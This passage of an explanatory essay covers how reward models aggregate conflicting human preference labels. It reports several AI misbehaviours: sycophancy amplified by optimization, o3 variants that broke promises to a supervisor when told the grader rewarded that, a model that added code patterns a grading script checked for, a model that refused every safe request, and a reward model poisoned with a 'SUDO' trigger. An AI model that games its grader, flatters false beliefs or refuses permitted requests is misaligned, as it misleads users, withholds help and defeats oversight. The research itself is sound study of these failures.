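The full answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. But the cautious answer wins the most comparisons in total, because everybody prefers it to the refusal. A reward model ranks options by how often they beat the others, which is the same method as the *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

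Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model scores one response higher than another if and only if the first has a higher Borda count. The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, a model that can give each one any score, unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists. It covers any hidden context, whether the missing fact is who judged, by what criterion or on which day.

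The reason is a balance like the one that fixed the gap for two responses. At the best fit, ignoring the small penalty, a response's predicted win rates must have the same total as its actual win rates. Raising a response's score raises its predicted total, so a response with a higher actual total needs a higher score. Because only the totals have to match, the reward model can get an individual comparison wrong. In the example, the best fit puts the cautious answer 0.31 points above the full answer and the full answer 1.24 points above the refusal. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 percent of raters will prefer the cautious answer to the full one, when only 40 percent do. With an evenly split reference model and β at 0.1, the policy gives the cautious answer about 95 percent of the time, so optimization has again picked a side, though not the majority's.

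If the developer had collected no comparisons involving a refusal, the full answer would have won 60 to 40. Adding a response that hardly anyone wants changes which of the other two the model learns to give. In *Cardiff*, by comparison, nobody would have thought the meaning of the inspection statute depended on how many unrelated offenses Congress listed beside it.

The Borda count is not clearly the wrong rule here, because forty percent of raters put the full answer last and nobody puts the cautious answer last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats Borda's failure to elect Condorcet winners as a known defect, though someone who values compromise might see it as an advantage. It is harder to dispute the survey's broader point that a preference-learning objective always implements some rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it.

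Siththaranjan and colleagues worry more about how strongly people feel. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. The low-income minority badly needs that information. Each comparison counts equally no matter how much is at stake, so the reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grant out. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because the comparisons don't contain the necessary information.

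They also prove a result that supports the noise view. If hidden context only adds random error to how much each response is worth to people, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response, the reward model ranks responses by their average worth. The proof also needs a mild condition on the shape of the errors. This is close to the case in which majority voting among raters works. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because income affects the value of one response far more than the other.

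The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose the 60 percent who want the full answer falsely claim to prefer the refusal to the cautious answer. The sums become 1.2 for the full answer, 1.0 for the refusal and 0.8 for the cautious answer, and the majority gets its first choice. Crowdworkers paid by the comparison have little reason to lie, but users rating a product they rely on might.

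Real data seldom meet the theorem's requirement that pairs be drawn uniformly at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a further complication that arises when the people who judge responses also write the prompts. Medical experts may ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. The labels on technical prompts then come mostly from experts, and the share p covers only the people who gave labels. A reward model that treats these labels as everyone's preference will mislead a layperson who asks the same question.

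### Cycles

The three-way cycle from the opening section, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two votes to one, is a special case of the same theorem. Each response gets two thirds of the votes in one comparison and one third in the other. All three sums are therefore 1.0, so no set of scores fits the cycle better than a three-way tie. With equal scores, the policy again behaves like the reference model.

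That result depends on the developer collecting equally many labels for each comparison. Suppose people's opinions stay the same, but the developer collects twice as many labels for A against B as for either other pair. A's win over B then counts double, and the best fit puts A about 0.13 points above C and C about 0.13 above B. These gaps are tiny, but with an evenly split reference model and β at 0.1, the policy gives A 75 percent of the time, C 20 percent and B 5 percent.

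### What trained reward models do with divided pairs

The derivation predicts that a reward model trained on every label will have low confidence on pairs that people disagree about and high confidence on pairs they agree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by training reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once on the majority verdict for each pair and once on every annotator's label. They evaluated the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

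Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models treated divided pairs much like agreed ones, whether they were trained on majority verdicts or on every label. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority verdicts gave its favored response an average 79 percent chance of winning, compared with 67 percent for the model trained on every label. They also trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores from averaged ratings. Its predicted scores differed by 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on divided pairs, so it was a little less decisive when people disagreed. But the scores differed by 1.34 points on the subset where annotators had strong preferences in both directions.

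Another test measured how well a small score gap identified the strongly divided pairs. It used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random divided pair has a smaller gap than a random other pair, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training on every label instead of majority verdicts changed AUROC from 0.458 to 0.438 on MultiPref and from 0.482 to 0.489 on HelpSteer2. Keeping the dissenting labels made the MultiPref model less confident in general, but no better at identifying divided pairs.

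Majority voting explains part of this departure from the ideal. It gives a 3-to-1 split the same label as a unanimous vote before training starts, so the dissent never reaches the reward model. Training on every label avoids that, but the derivation also assumes that the reward model can set the gap for each pair separately. A real reward model has to generalize to pairs it wasn't trained on. If annotators usually prefer detailed answers, the 356-word reply about necklaces will get a high score, and that score won't show whether people would agree with it.

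A pair can count as divided when only one of four annotators dissents. For a 3-to-1 split, the ideal prediction is 75 percent, which is not far from what these models gave. They fell further short on the agreed pairs, where the ideal prediction is close to 100 percent. It may be fairer to call the models moderately confident about everything than overconfident about divisive pairs. The effect on the policy is much the same either way. A prediction of 67 percent corresponds to a reward gap of 0.71. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that favors neither response, that gap is enough to make the policy choose one side 99.9 percent of the time.

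Some of the missing information can be recovered from the text. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each response, AUROC rose to 0.615 on MultiPref and as high as 0.648 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but still unreliable. AI judges seem to pick a winner about as often on divided pairs as on agreed ones. One widely used judging prompt produced a winner on 73.8 percent of the divided MultiPref pairs and 73.1 percent of the agreed ones.

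### How a slight bias in the labels grows

The exponent that turns 60/40 into 98/2 also amplifies any consistent bias among raters, even one too small to notice in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works this out for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief.

Suppose users say that antibiotics cure colds, and the reference model agrees with them 30 percent of the time. Raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 52 percent of the time. If all agreeing responses score alike and all correcting ones do too, the agreeing responses score 0.08 higher. The policy then agrees 32 percent of the time with β at 1, 49 percent with β at 0.1, and 96 percent with β at 0.02.

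Shapira and colleagues prove a more general version, in which scores can vary within each group. The change in how often the optimal policy agrees is proportional to the covariance, under the reference model, between agreeing and exp(r/β). Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones. When optimization is weak, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average scores. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly, agreeing responses have the higher average score precisely when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction is positive. If the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

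Averaging log-odds can favor a different response than counting which one wins more comparisons. Suppose raters choose agreement over correction 55 percent of the time on nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5 percent of the time on the tenth, where the agreeing response is dangerous. The log-odds for agreement add up to 1.8 on the first nine and are −2.9 on the tenth, so correction scores higher on average even though agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons.

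Strong optimization can reverse the direction again, because it favors the highest scores over the average. For example, every correcting response might score 0.1, while 99 percent of agreeing responses score zero and the other 1 percent, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreeing responses have the lower average, and with β at 1 the policy moves toward correction. With β at 0.2, the charming 1 percent dominates and the policy moves heavily toward agreement, which a developer who checked only average scores would not expect.

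Shapira and colleagues note that optimization has little to amplify when the reference model almost never agrees with false beliefs. In the antibiotics example, this protection weakens as β falls. If the reference model agrees 1 percent of the time, the optimized policy agrees about 2 percent of the time with β at 0.1 but 36 percent with β at 0.02.

To see how common the bias is, they added a user's mistaken belief to questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple form of optimization that gets stronger as the number of responses grows. Stronger optimization produced more agreement on the prompts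 where agreement scored higher and less on the others.

So the same pressure made the model more truthful on most prompts and more sycophantic on a sizable minority. The 30 to 40 percent is a rough estimate because the researchers told a model whether to agree with the user or correct them, and responses it wrote without those instructions might score differently. The theorems also assume unlimited labels and perfect optimization.

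The source of the bias is less certain. Raters may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worst when the people who write the prompts also judge the responses. A developer could test this by sending the same response pairs to the prompt's author and to a stranger.

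## Does a model look for cues that tell it which label applies?

The people who write prompts often judge the responses as well, so the wording of a prompt can reveal something about its judge. In the algebra for divided labels, the reward model had no such clue and could only predict the overall split. If a feature of the prompt predicts which of two conflicting labels the judge will give, the reward model can fit the data better by making its scores depend on that feature. Training pushes it to do so even if the feature has nothing to do with which response is better.

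### A drug name that predicts the rater

Suppose nurses wrote and judged half of the painkiller questions, and people with no medical training wrote and judged the other half. The nurses choose the frank answer 90 percent of the time and the others 30 percent, so 60 percent of all the labels favor it. For the drug's name, 80 percent of the nurses' prompts use "acetaminophen," and 80 percent of the others' prompts use "Tylenol," a brand name for the same drug.

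"Acetaminophen" prompts then come mainly from nurses, and 78 percent of the labels on these prompts favor the frank answer (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). For "Tylenol" prompts, the share is 42 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3).

A reward model that ignores the wording does best by predicting 60 percent for every prompt, for an average loss of 0.673. That prediction is 18 points too low for "acetaminophen" and 18 points too high for "Tylenol," so the two sets of labels push the score gap in opposite directions. Training can fit both sets by letting the drug name change the gap, and it keeps widening the difference until the predictions reach 78 and 42 percent, where the average loss is 0.604. The reduction of 0.069 is the *mutual information* between the wording and the label, a standard measure of how much knowing one helps predict the other. It is zero only when both wordings have the same split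 of labels. If the drug name identified every nurse correctly, the loss would fall to 0.468.

For the drug name to do this, the reward model has to score frankness higher under one name than under the other. A bonus that both responses receive leaves the gap between them unchanged. If the reference model is evenly split between the two answers, the policy then behaves as follows.

| What the reward model uses | Labels favoring the frank answer | Score gap | Frank answers, β = 1 | Frank answers, β = 0.1 |
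|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| Prompt has "acetaminophen" | 78% | 1.27 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| Prompt has "Tylenol" | 42% | −0.32 | 42% | 4% |

So at a β of 0.1, a fairly weak association between a word and a profession almost entirely determines which response the model gives. A user who types the generic name after reading the small print on her box gets the dose, while one who types the brand name is referred to a pharmacist.

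This can help if users want the same answers as the raters did and their wording follows the same pattern. A policy that chooses its answer entirely by the drug name would then satisfy 78 percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second, or 68 percent overall, compared with 60 percent for a policy that is always frank. But if half of users choose each word and their choice is no longer related to their profession, the same policy satisfies only 50 percent of them, and ignoring the word would work better.

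Some cues separate conflicting labels only by chance. Suppose a dataset contains only ten conflicting labels on some kind of question, and the prompts have 1,000 features that are each present or absent at random, such as a question mark or a greeting. About two of those features will separate the labels perfectly. Adding more labels quickly removes this kind of cue, but a million more labels from the same nurses and laypeople would leave the drug name as useful as before.

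### Sound distinctions and accidents of data collection

A court that treats installing license plates as an exception to the ban on January 1 work also bases its decision on a feature of the case. The court can give a reason for the exception, which a reward model does not have to do, but the model's distinction is sometimes just as good. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that people value conciseness more in a summary than in creative writing. That difference could lead to opposite labels on short and long responses, and a reward model that learned to check the type of task would have learned something true about what people want.

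The other possibility has a long history in machine learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a program that was trained to find pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognize which hospital had taken them. Presumably some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, so the hospital was a good predictor until somebody used the program elsewhere.

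A sound distinction and an accidental one lower the loss by the same amount if they predict the labels equally well. A developer can tell them apart by changing only the cue and checking whether the rater's preference changes. If the developer replaced "Tylenol" with "acetaminophen" and sent the prompt back to the same nurse, she would presumably still want the frank answer. If the developer replaced "summarize this" with "write a story about this," the same rater might well change her mind about length.

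Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take the conditions for this kind of inference from the statistics of medical trials. One is that people with different aims must not systematically judge different texts, unless the analyst knows their aims and adjusts for them. Another, called *positivity*, is that every relevant combination has some chance of appearing in the data. In the drug example, a few nurses wrote "Tylenol," so a developer who knew which raters were nurses could compare the two wordings within each group. If no nurse had written it, the developer would be unable to tell from any number of labels whether the word or the profession mattered.

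### Helpful and harmless labels

Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels violate the positivity condition completely. Annotators judged responses by helpfulness in the helpful part of the data, where the prompts are mostly requests for assistance, and by harmlessness in the harmless part, where the prompts are mostly attempts to draw out harmful replies. Nobody judged responses to a request for a bread recipe by harmlessness, or responses to a request for burglary instructions by helpfulness. A reward model trained on both parts can therefore fit the conflicting criteria without contradiction, because the kind of prompt always shows which criterion the annotator used.

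Siththaranjan and colleagues had filled in the missing combinations with synthetic labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used this extended dataset to vary how often the prompt type matched the criterion. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with both criteria equally common. The two matched every time in the first set, as in the original data, and 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of the time in the others. At 50 percent, the prompt type no longer predicts the criterion.

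They tested three reward models, and all three received the criterion as an input. This is more than an ordinary reward model gets. Each was a small network that worked from Llama-3-8B's numerical representation of the prompt and response:

- The base model fed that representation and the criterion into a single network.
- The multihead model first built its own internal representation of the text, without using the criterion, and then had one output for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.
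- The adversarial model added a further network that tried to guess the criterion from the internal representation, while the rest of the model trained to make the guess fail. The aim was to remove whatever marked a prompt as ordinary or hostile and keep whatever made a response good.

The table gives their accuracy on new comparisons in which the prompt type and the criterion did not match. Guessing would score 50 percent.

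| Training comparisons that matched | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 60% | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

Models trained only on matched comparisons did little better than guessing on mismatched ones, even though the input stated the right criterion. The stated criterion and the prompt type had been interchangeable during training, so there was no pressure to rely on the criterion instead of the prompt type. Even the few points above 50% may not reflect any use of the criterion, because a model that ignored it and always applied the standard that usually goes with the prompt would still be right whenever helpfulness and harmlessness favored the same response.

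The better designs did not help in that situation, and the adversarial model did slightly worse than the base model. The better designs began to help once the data contained some exceptions. With only one comparison in ten mismatched, the adversarial model got just over half of the improvement it would get from a fully balanced dataset. The base model, which gains less from a balanced dataset, got about a fifth of its improvement. A modest number of labels that break the pattern can therefore help a lot, at least when the model is designed to use them.

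A developer might not notice the problem, because reward models are usually tested on data collected in the same way as the training set. On new comparisons that did match, accuracy was highest when all the training data matched. The adversarial model scored 68.4 percent after training on fully matched data and 66.3 percent after training on balanced data, and the base model scored 64.1 and 60.9 percent. A developer who ran only this test would choose the models that failed on everything else.

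A good part of the difficulty with the mismatched combinations may come from their labels, which are synthetic, and no model scored above about 64 percent on them. Developers also normally train the whole language model when they build a reward model, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained only small networks on top of a fixed one. A larger trainable model might separate the two criteria better, but it could also pick up on the prompt type more easily. If each prompt type always appears with the same criterion in the training data, no model design can separate their effects using that data.

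A cue can also lie in the responses. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar labeled the UltraFeedback dataset with a fixed formula that weighted instruction-following three times as heavily as truthfulness, then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. On test pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy was 64.5 percent when the qualities were uncorrelated in training, 59.7 percent at a correlation of 0.6, and 57.8 percent at 0.9. Accuracy on pairs resembling the training data fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent.

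The explanation is a shortage of pairs in which each response is better on one of the two qualities, since only those pairs can show how much each quality counts. If the differences in the two qualities follow a normal distribution, such pairs make up half of the total when the correlation is zero, but only about 14 percent when it is 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so a reward model trained on it in the ordinary way is probably already somewhat unreliable at telling which of the two qualities the labels reward.

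### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

If cues matter this much, conflicting labels that follow a pattern should affect a model differently from conflicting labels that don't. Krestnikov (2026) tested a version of this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, under much cleaner conditions than preference data allow. The experiments concern mathematics and use only language models that learn to predict text, with no annotators or reward model.

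Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the data, while in the other a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type. Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained models gave to the correct solutions.

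Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together, so that a model with no preference for truth would score exactly 50 percent. Comparing it with one wrong solution at a time would be misleading. If the error in a problem could take any of ten forms, a model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give 50 percent probability to the right answer and 5 percent to each wrong one. The right answer would then win every head-to-head comparison, even though the model had no preference for truth.

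At 86 million parameters, the largest of the four sizes in the main experiment, the correct solution got 59.0 percent of the probability against random errors. The older head-to-head measure gave 87.4 percent for the same models. A second set of problems, built differently, gave 59.4 percent. The preference also survived when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies would give the truth 20 percent, and the trained models gave it 36 percent. (The smaller models scored below 50 percent in the main experiment, but part of the reason is that they spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training.)

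Models of every size showed no preference for the truth when the false solutions followed one consistent rule. They preferred the correct solution 43.5 to 48.8 percent of the time, and roughly half of the shortfall from 50 percent disappeared when the two solutions were equally long. Krestnikov found the same pattern with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo." Models trained on an even mixture of true and altered paragraphs rated the true one as more probable in slightly under half of the pairs. The exception was a consistent rule that made only the first multiplication in each problem wrong. Models preferred the correct solution over that rule's solution 55.6 percent of the time, and Krestnikov could not establish why.

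A further experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, varied only how the wrong answers in the data were chosen. The choice was either random or determined by a digit in the problem, which set which of ten fixed offsets was added to the correct answer. If the offset for 3 were 7, a false solution to 23 × 14 would give 329 instead of 322. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9 percent when the choice was random but fell below half, to 43.4 percent, when the digit determined it. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which the models found harder to learn, the share was about 49 percent. When it followed a deterministic formula that was too hard for the models to learn, the share was 54.8 percent, almost the same as with a random choice.

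The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer that the digit selected, by 65 percent to 35. Its overall share was low because of the other wrong answers on the list, and Krestnikov warns that the models may have been less sure of the arithmetic. The digit also plays a different role from the drug name in the painkiller example, because it predicts which wrong answer a false solution will give but not whether a solution will be false. The experiment shows that errors compete better with the truth when a model can predict them, but it doesn't show that models identify which of two sources they are reading.

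The disagreement between raters also differs in form. A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so careless raters can't spread their mistakes over ten wrong answers to the same pair. They can spread them over different pairs, though, and there the comparison seems fair. Occasional misclicks only shrink the gap a reward model learns between two responses, but if raters reliably penalize any mention of a dose, the model can learn that as a rule, and nothing in training would remove the rule just because it is wrong.

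### When the grader is the cue

Lawyers who face conflicting precedents often try to find out which judge will hear the case instead of asking what the law is. Fuller disliked legal theories that reduced law to guessing what a judge will do, but such guessing is rational when the rules give no answer. A language model might similarly condition on its belief about who is scoring the response and what the scorer likes, rather than on a drug name or a type of prompt.

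Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this behavior, which they call *reward-seeking*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. The definition excludes a model that answers frankly about acetaminophen and cautiously about Tylenol because those answers happened to score well, since such a model need not represent a grader.

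When the grader rewards what the developer wants, trying to please either one produces the same response, so ordinary behavior can't reveal reward-seeking. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed about these preferences. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Both copies then did the same task, and the difference in their behavior measured how much the grader's supposed preferences mattered. The researchers used training instead of the simpler method of putting the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

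The experiments mainly tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version the rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

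Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than it had before reading any, so the gap is more informative than the rates themselves. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents drew attention to honesty in general. They found a similar upward trend on 14 coding evaluations, where the supposed preferences concerned harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks. The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the effect changed comparatively little during training.

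Training a model to cheat on tests had a larger effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version that had learned to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86 points.

It isn't clear how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect. The amount or variety of that training may explain the difference, but comparing two model families can't show which, if either, does.

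There are theoretical reasons to suspect both. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants is a general strategy that scores well in many environments. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to argue that enough variety in the training tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help to test arguments like these.

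### Do contradictory labels encourage grader-reading?

None of these studies varied whether labels contradicted one another. The o3 versions became more sensitive to the grader during a run that, as far as Højmark and colleagues describe it, nobody had designed to contain conflicting rewards. So contradiction is probably not necessary for reward-seeking. The claim that it makes reward-seeking more likely is an inference, though a simple one.

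Suppose half of a policy's training tasks use a grader that gives one point for a frank answer and nothing for a referral, and the other half use a grader that does the reverse. A policy that can't distinguish the graders averages half a point whichever answer it gives. If it identifies the grader correctly 80 percent of the time and gives the answer that grader rewards, it averages 0.8. Identifying the grader raises the score because the graders conflict. If both rewarded frank answers, the policy could earn the full point every time without identifying the grader.

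This requires something the policy sees to reveal which grader is in use, such as the format of the task or a file in its working directory. That is realistic for models that work as agents. Højmark and colleagues show a version of o3 that added an irrelevant pattern to its code because a grading script in its workspace checked for it, although they chose such examples for effect. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* says more generally that developers now alternate between many training objectives, and that the outcome depends partly on how easily a model can distinguish the environments. One outcome it describes is a *conditional policy*, which in this example would be frank in one environment and cautious in the other.

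A conditional policy of that kind might not be a reward-seeker, since it could have learned that referrals suit medical chats and directness suits coding tasks without representing a grader at all. A researcher could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with graders that agree and one with graders that conflict, and then apply the invented-document test to both. A wider gap in the second copy would be good evidence that conflict between graders itself makes a model more likely to look for cues about what its grader wants.

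The inference is weakest for ordinary preference training, in which a single reward model scores every response. The nurses' and laypeople's labels have already been combined into one set of scores before the policy starts training. There is no second grader to detect, and the policy can earn all the available reward by being frank about acetaminophen and cautious about Tylenol.

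## Do conflicting refusal labels make safety behavior unstable?

Safety behavior is *unstable* if a model's decision changes because of something that should not matter, such as a paraphrase of the request, a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training or in writing a response), or retraining under the same rules. For example, a policy that gives the dose for acetaminophen but withholds it for Tylenol is unstable, because the two names refer to the same drug.

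A refusal policy can be stable and still annoy people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention developers who make a model refuse whenever any user thinks it should. Such a model turns away many people with harmless questions, but it does so every time, however the questions are worded. People who dislike it object to the rule itself. A user who gets the dose on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday can't tell what the rule is, which is much closer to Fuller's complaint.

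### Why a close vote might flip

In theory, conflicting labels could cause instability by leading a reward model to score answering and refusing almost equally. A 90/10 split of labels gives a score gap of 2.2, and a 60/40 split gives 0.41. Suppose that rewording a request shifts the gap at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ranking would then reverse on about 21 percent of the 60/40 requests and 47 percent of the 51/49 ones, but almost never on the 90/10 ones. On this account, instability requires both a reward model that is sensitive to wording and a score gap small enough for rewording to reverse the ranking.

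Retraining could have a similar effect. If raters are evenly divided over whether to refuse and a developer collects 100 labels, chance will produce a split of 55/45 or more lopsided about 37 percent of the time. With β at 0.1 and an evenly split reference model, a 55/45 split makes the policy choose the favored response 88 percent of the time. A developer who collected 100 new labels from the same raters could end up with the opposite policy. With 10,000 labels, chance typically moves the split by only half a point and the refusal rate stays between about 45 and 55 percent, but the policy then answers the same request about half the time and refuses it the other half.

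The problem with this argument is that the reward models Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested often didn't learn smaller gaps for pairs that annotators disagreed on. If the gap is as wide for a disputed refusal as for an undisputed one, the dispute hasn't moved the model closer to the line between refusing and complying.

### Disagreement over refusals and harm

People give conflicting labels on safety questions, but they often disagree about something other than whether to refuse. The table shows the four causes of disagreement in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' taxonomy that concern refusals, each as a share of the 100 divided pairs from each dataset.

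| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet: one response lists some, the other says there are none | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled arithmetic question: one response attempts it, the other says it can't be evaluated | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the U.S. government | 5% | 4% |
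| One refusal or another | A question about why Latinos are "privileged": one response discusses privilege in general, the other apologizes and corrects the premise | 20% | 0% |

In MultiPref, annotators divided over two styles of refusal four times as often as over a refusal and an answer. The estimate is loose, since 5 percent means five pairs. But if both responses in a pair are refusals, a conflict between the labels can only make the wording of the refusal less predictable. It gives the model no reason to switch between refusing and answering. (HelpSteer2 has no such pairs in the sample, presumably because its prompts lead to fewer refusals.)

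Disagreement about harm itself is much more common. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which testers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 people for careless work, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. About 60 percent of all judgments were "safe," 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure."

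The researchers also had in-house safety experts label each conversation, and the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34 percent. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe on 30 percent, and the reverse happened on 4 percent. Random mistakes would not produce such a lopsided result. The experts write guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying a stricter policy than most people would choose. A developer who mixed the two sets of labels would have contradictory labels on about a third of the conversations, even after taking a majority vote of the 104 people in the crowd.

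In the PluriHarms ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent raters, people disagreed most about prompts with middling to fairly high levels of harm. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful, and then selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One of the most disputed prompts asks which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Raters largely agreed on six extra prompts from the extremes, giving the harmful ones an average of 92 out of 100 and the harmless ones 7.

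Some of this variation reflects consistent differences between people rather than momentary changes in judgment. GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of about 20 points when given 100 of that person's other ratings, compared with about 25 points when given the group's average ratings instead. However, participants were rating the harm that a helpful answer could do, and someone who rates a request at 60 may still want a model to answer it, so their disagreements do not translate directly into conflicting refusal labels.

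### A model that refused every safe request

More detailed instructions should reduce such conflicts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, warn that raters with vague instructions may fall back on personal bias. In an early OpenAI experiment, raters without detailed instructions ranked responses to requests about self-harm. Some favored responses that gave the number of a U.S. suicide hotline, which would not have helped someone in another country.

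For a later experiment, the team used experienced raters and detailed guidelines. A perfect refusal of a forbidden request earned a 7, and a response with forbidden content earned a 1. The first model trained on these ratings refused every safe request in the evaluation. The researchers traced this to a gap in the data rather than to confused raters. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a badly rated refusal, so the full dataset contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety ratings made up only about 1 percent of its training data.

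Mu and colleagues then added a bad refusal to the data for every safe request and retrained the model. In a human evaluation, the retrained model answered about 85 percent of safe requests, compared with 98 percent for a model trained only on helpfulness data. Their own method has a language model check each response against specific statements such as "contains a short apology." The model trained with it answered 97 percent of safe requests but produced forbidden content in about 3 percent of cases, while the model trained on human ratings produced none.

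Over-refusal and instability are different failures, because a model that refuses everything is completely stable. Neither is good evidence of contradictory labels. Detailed rules also did not remove all the conflict. When automated labels marked a request as one the model should answer, human labels agreed only 85 percent of the time.

### Rewordings that flip a reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures instability more directly. It defines a reward model as unstable on a pair of responses if the model ranks them correctly at first but reverses the ranking after a change that keeps their substance and would not alter a person's preference. The researchers tried three kinds of change.

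For paraphrases, they calculated which words in each response most affected the score, had GPT-4o rewrite those words without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. They also tried adding a sentence to each response, such as "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better one and "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. The last change, inserting "SUDO" into the prompt, applied only to a reward model that other researchers had poisoned to reverse its rankings when that word appears.

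The table gives results on pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness test set. The flip rates cover only pairs the model ranked correctly at first.

| Reward model | Correct at first | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver, 7 billion parameters | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
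| Poisoned model, 7 billion parameters | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

These are closer to worst-case rates than to everyday ones, because the researchers kept searching for a rewording that worked. A user who happens to phrase a question differently is much less likely to find one. It is also doubtful that the added sentences should make no difference, since a person who knew nothing about the subject might reasonably trust an answer less if it ended with a warning that it was misleading.

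Beaver flipped most often, although its developers had trained it for safety. The models that agreed with the human labels more often also flipped less often, as one would expect if flips happen mainly where the margin is narrow. But four models are too few to rely on, and they differ in many other ways.

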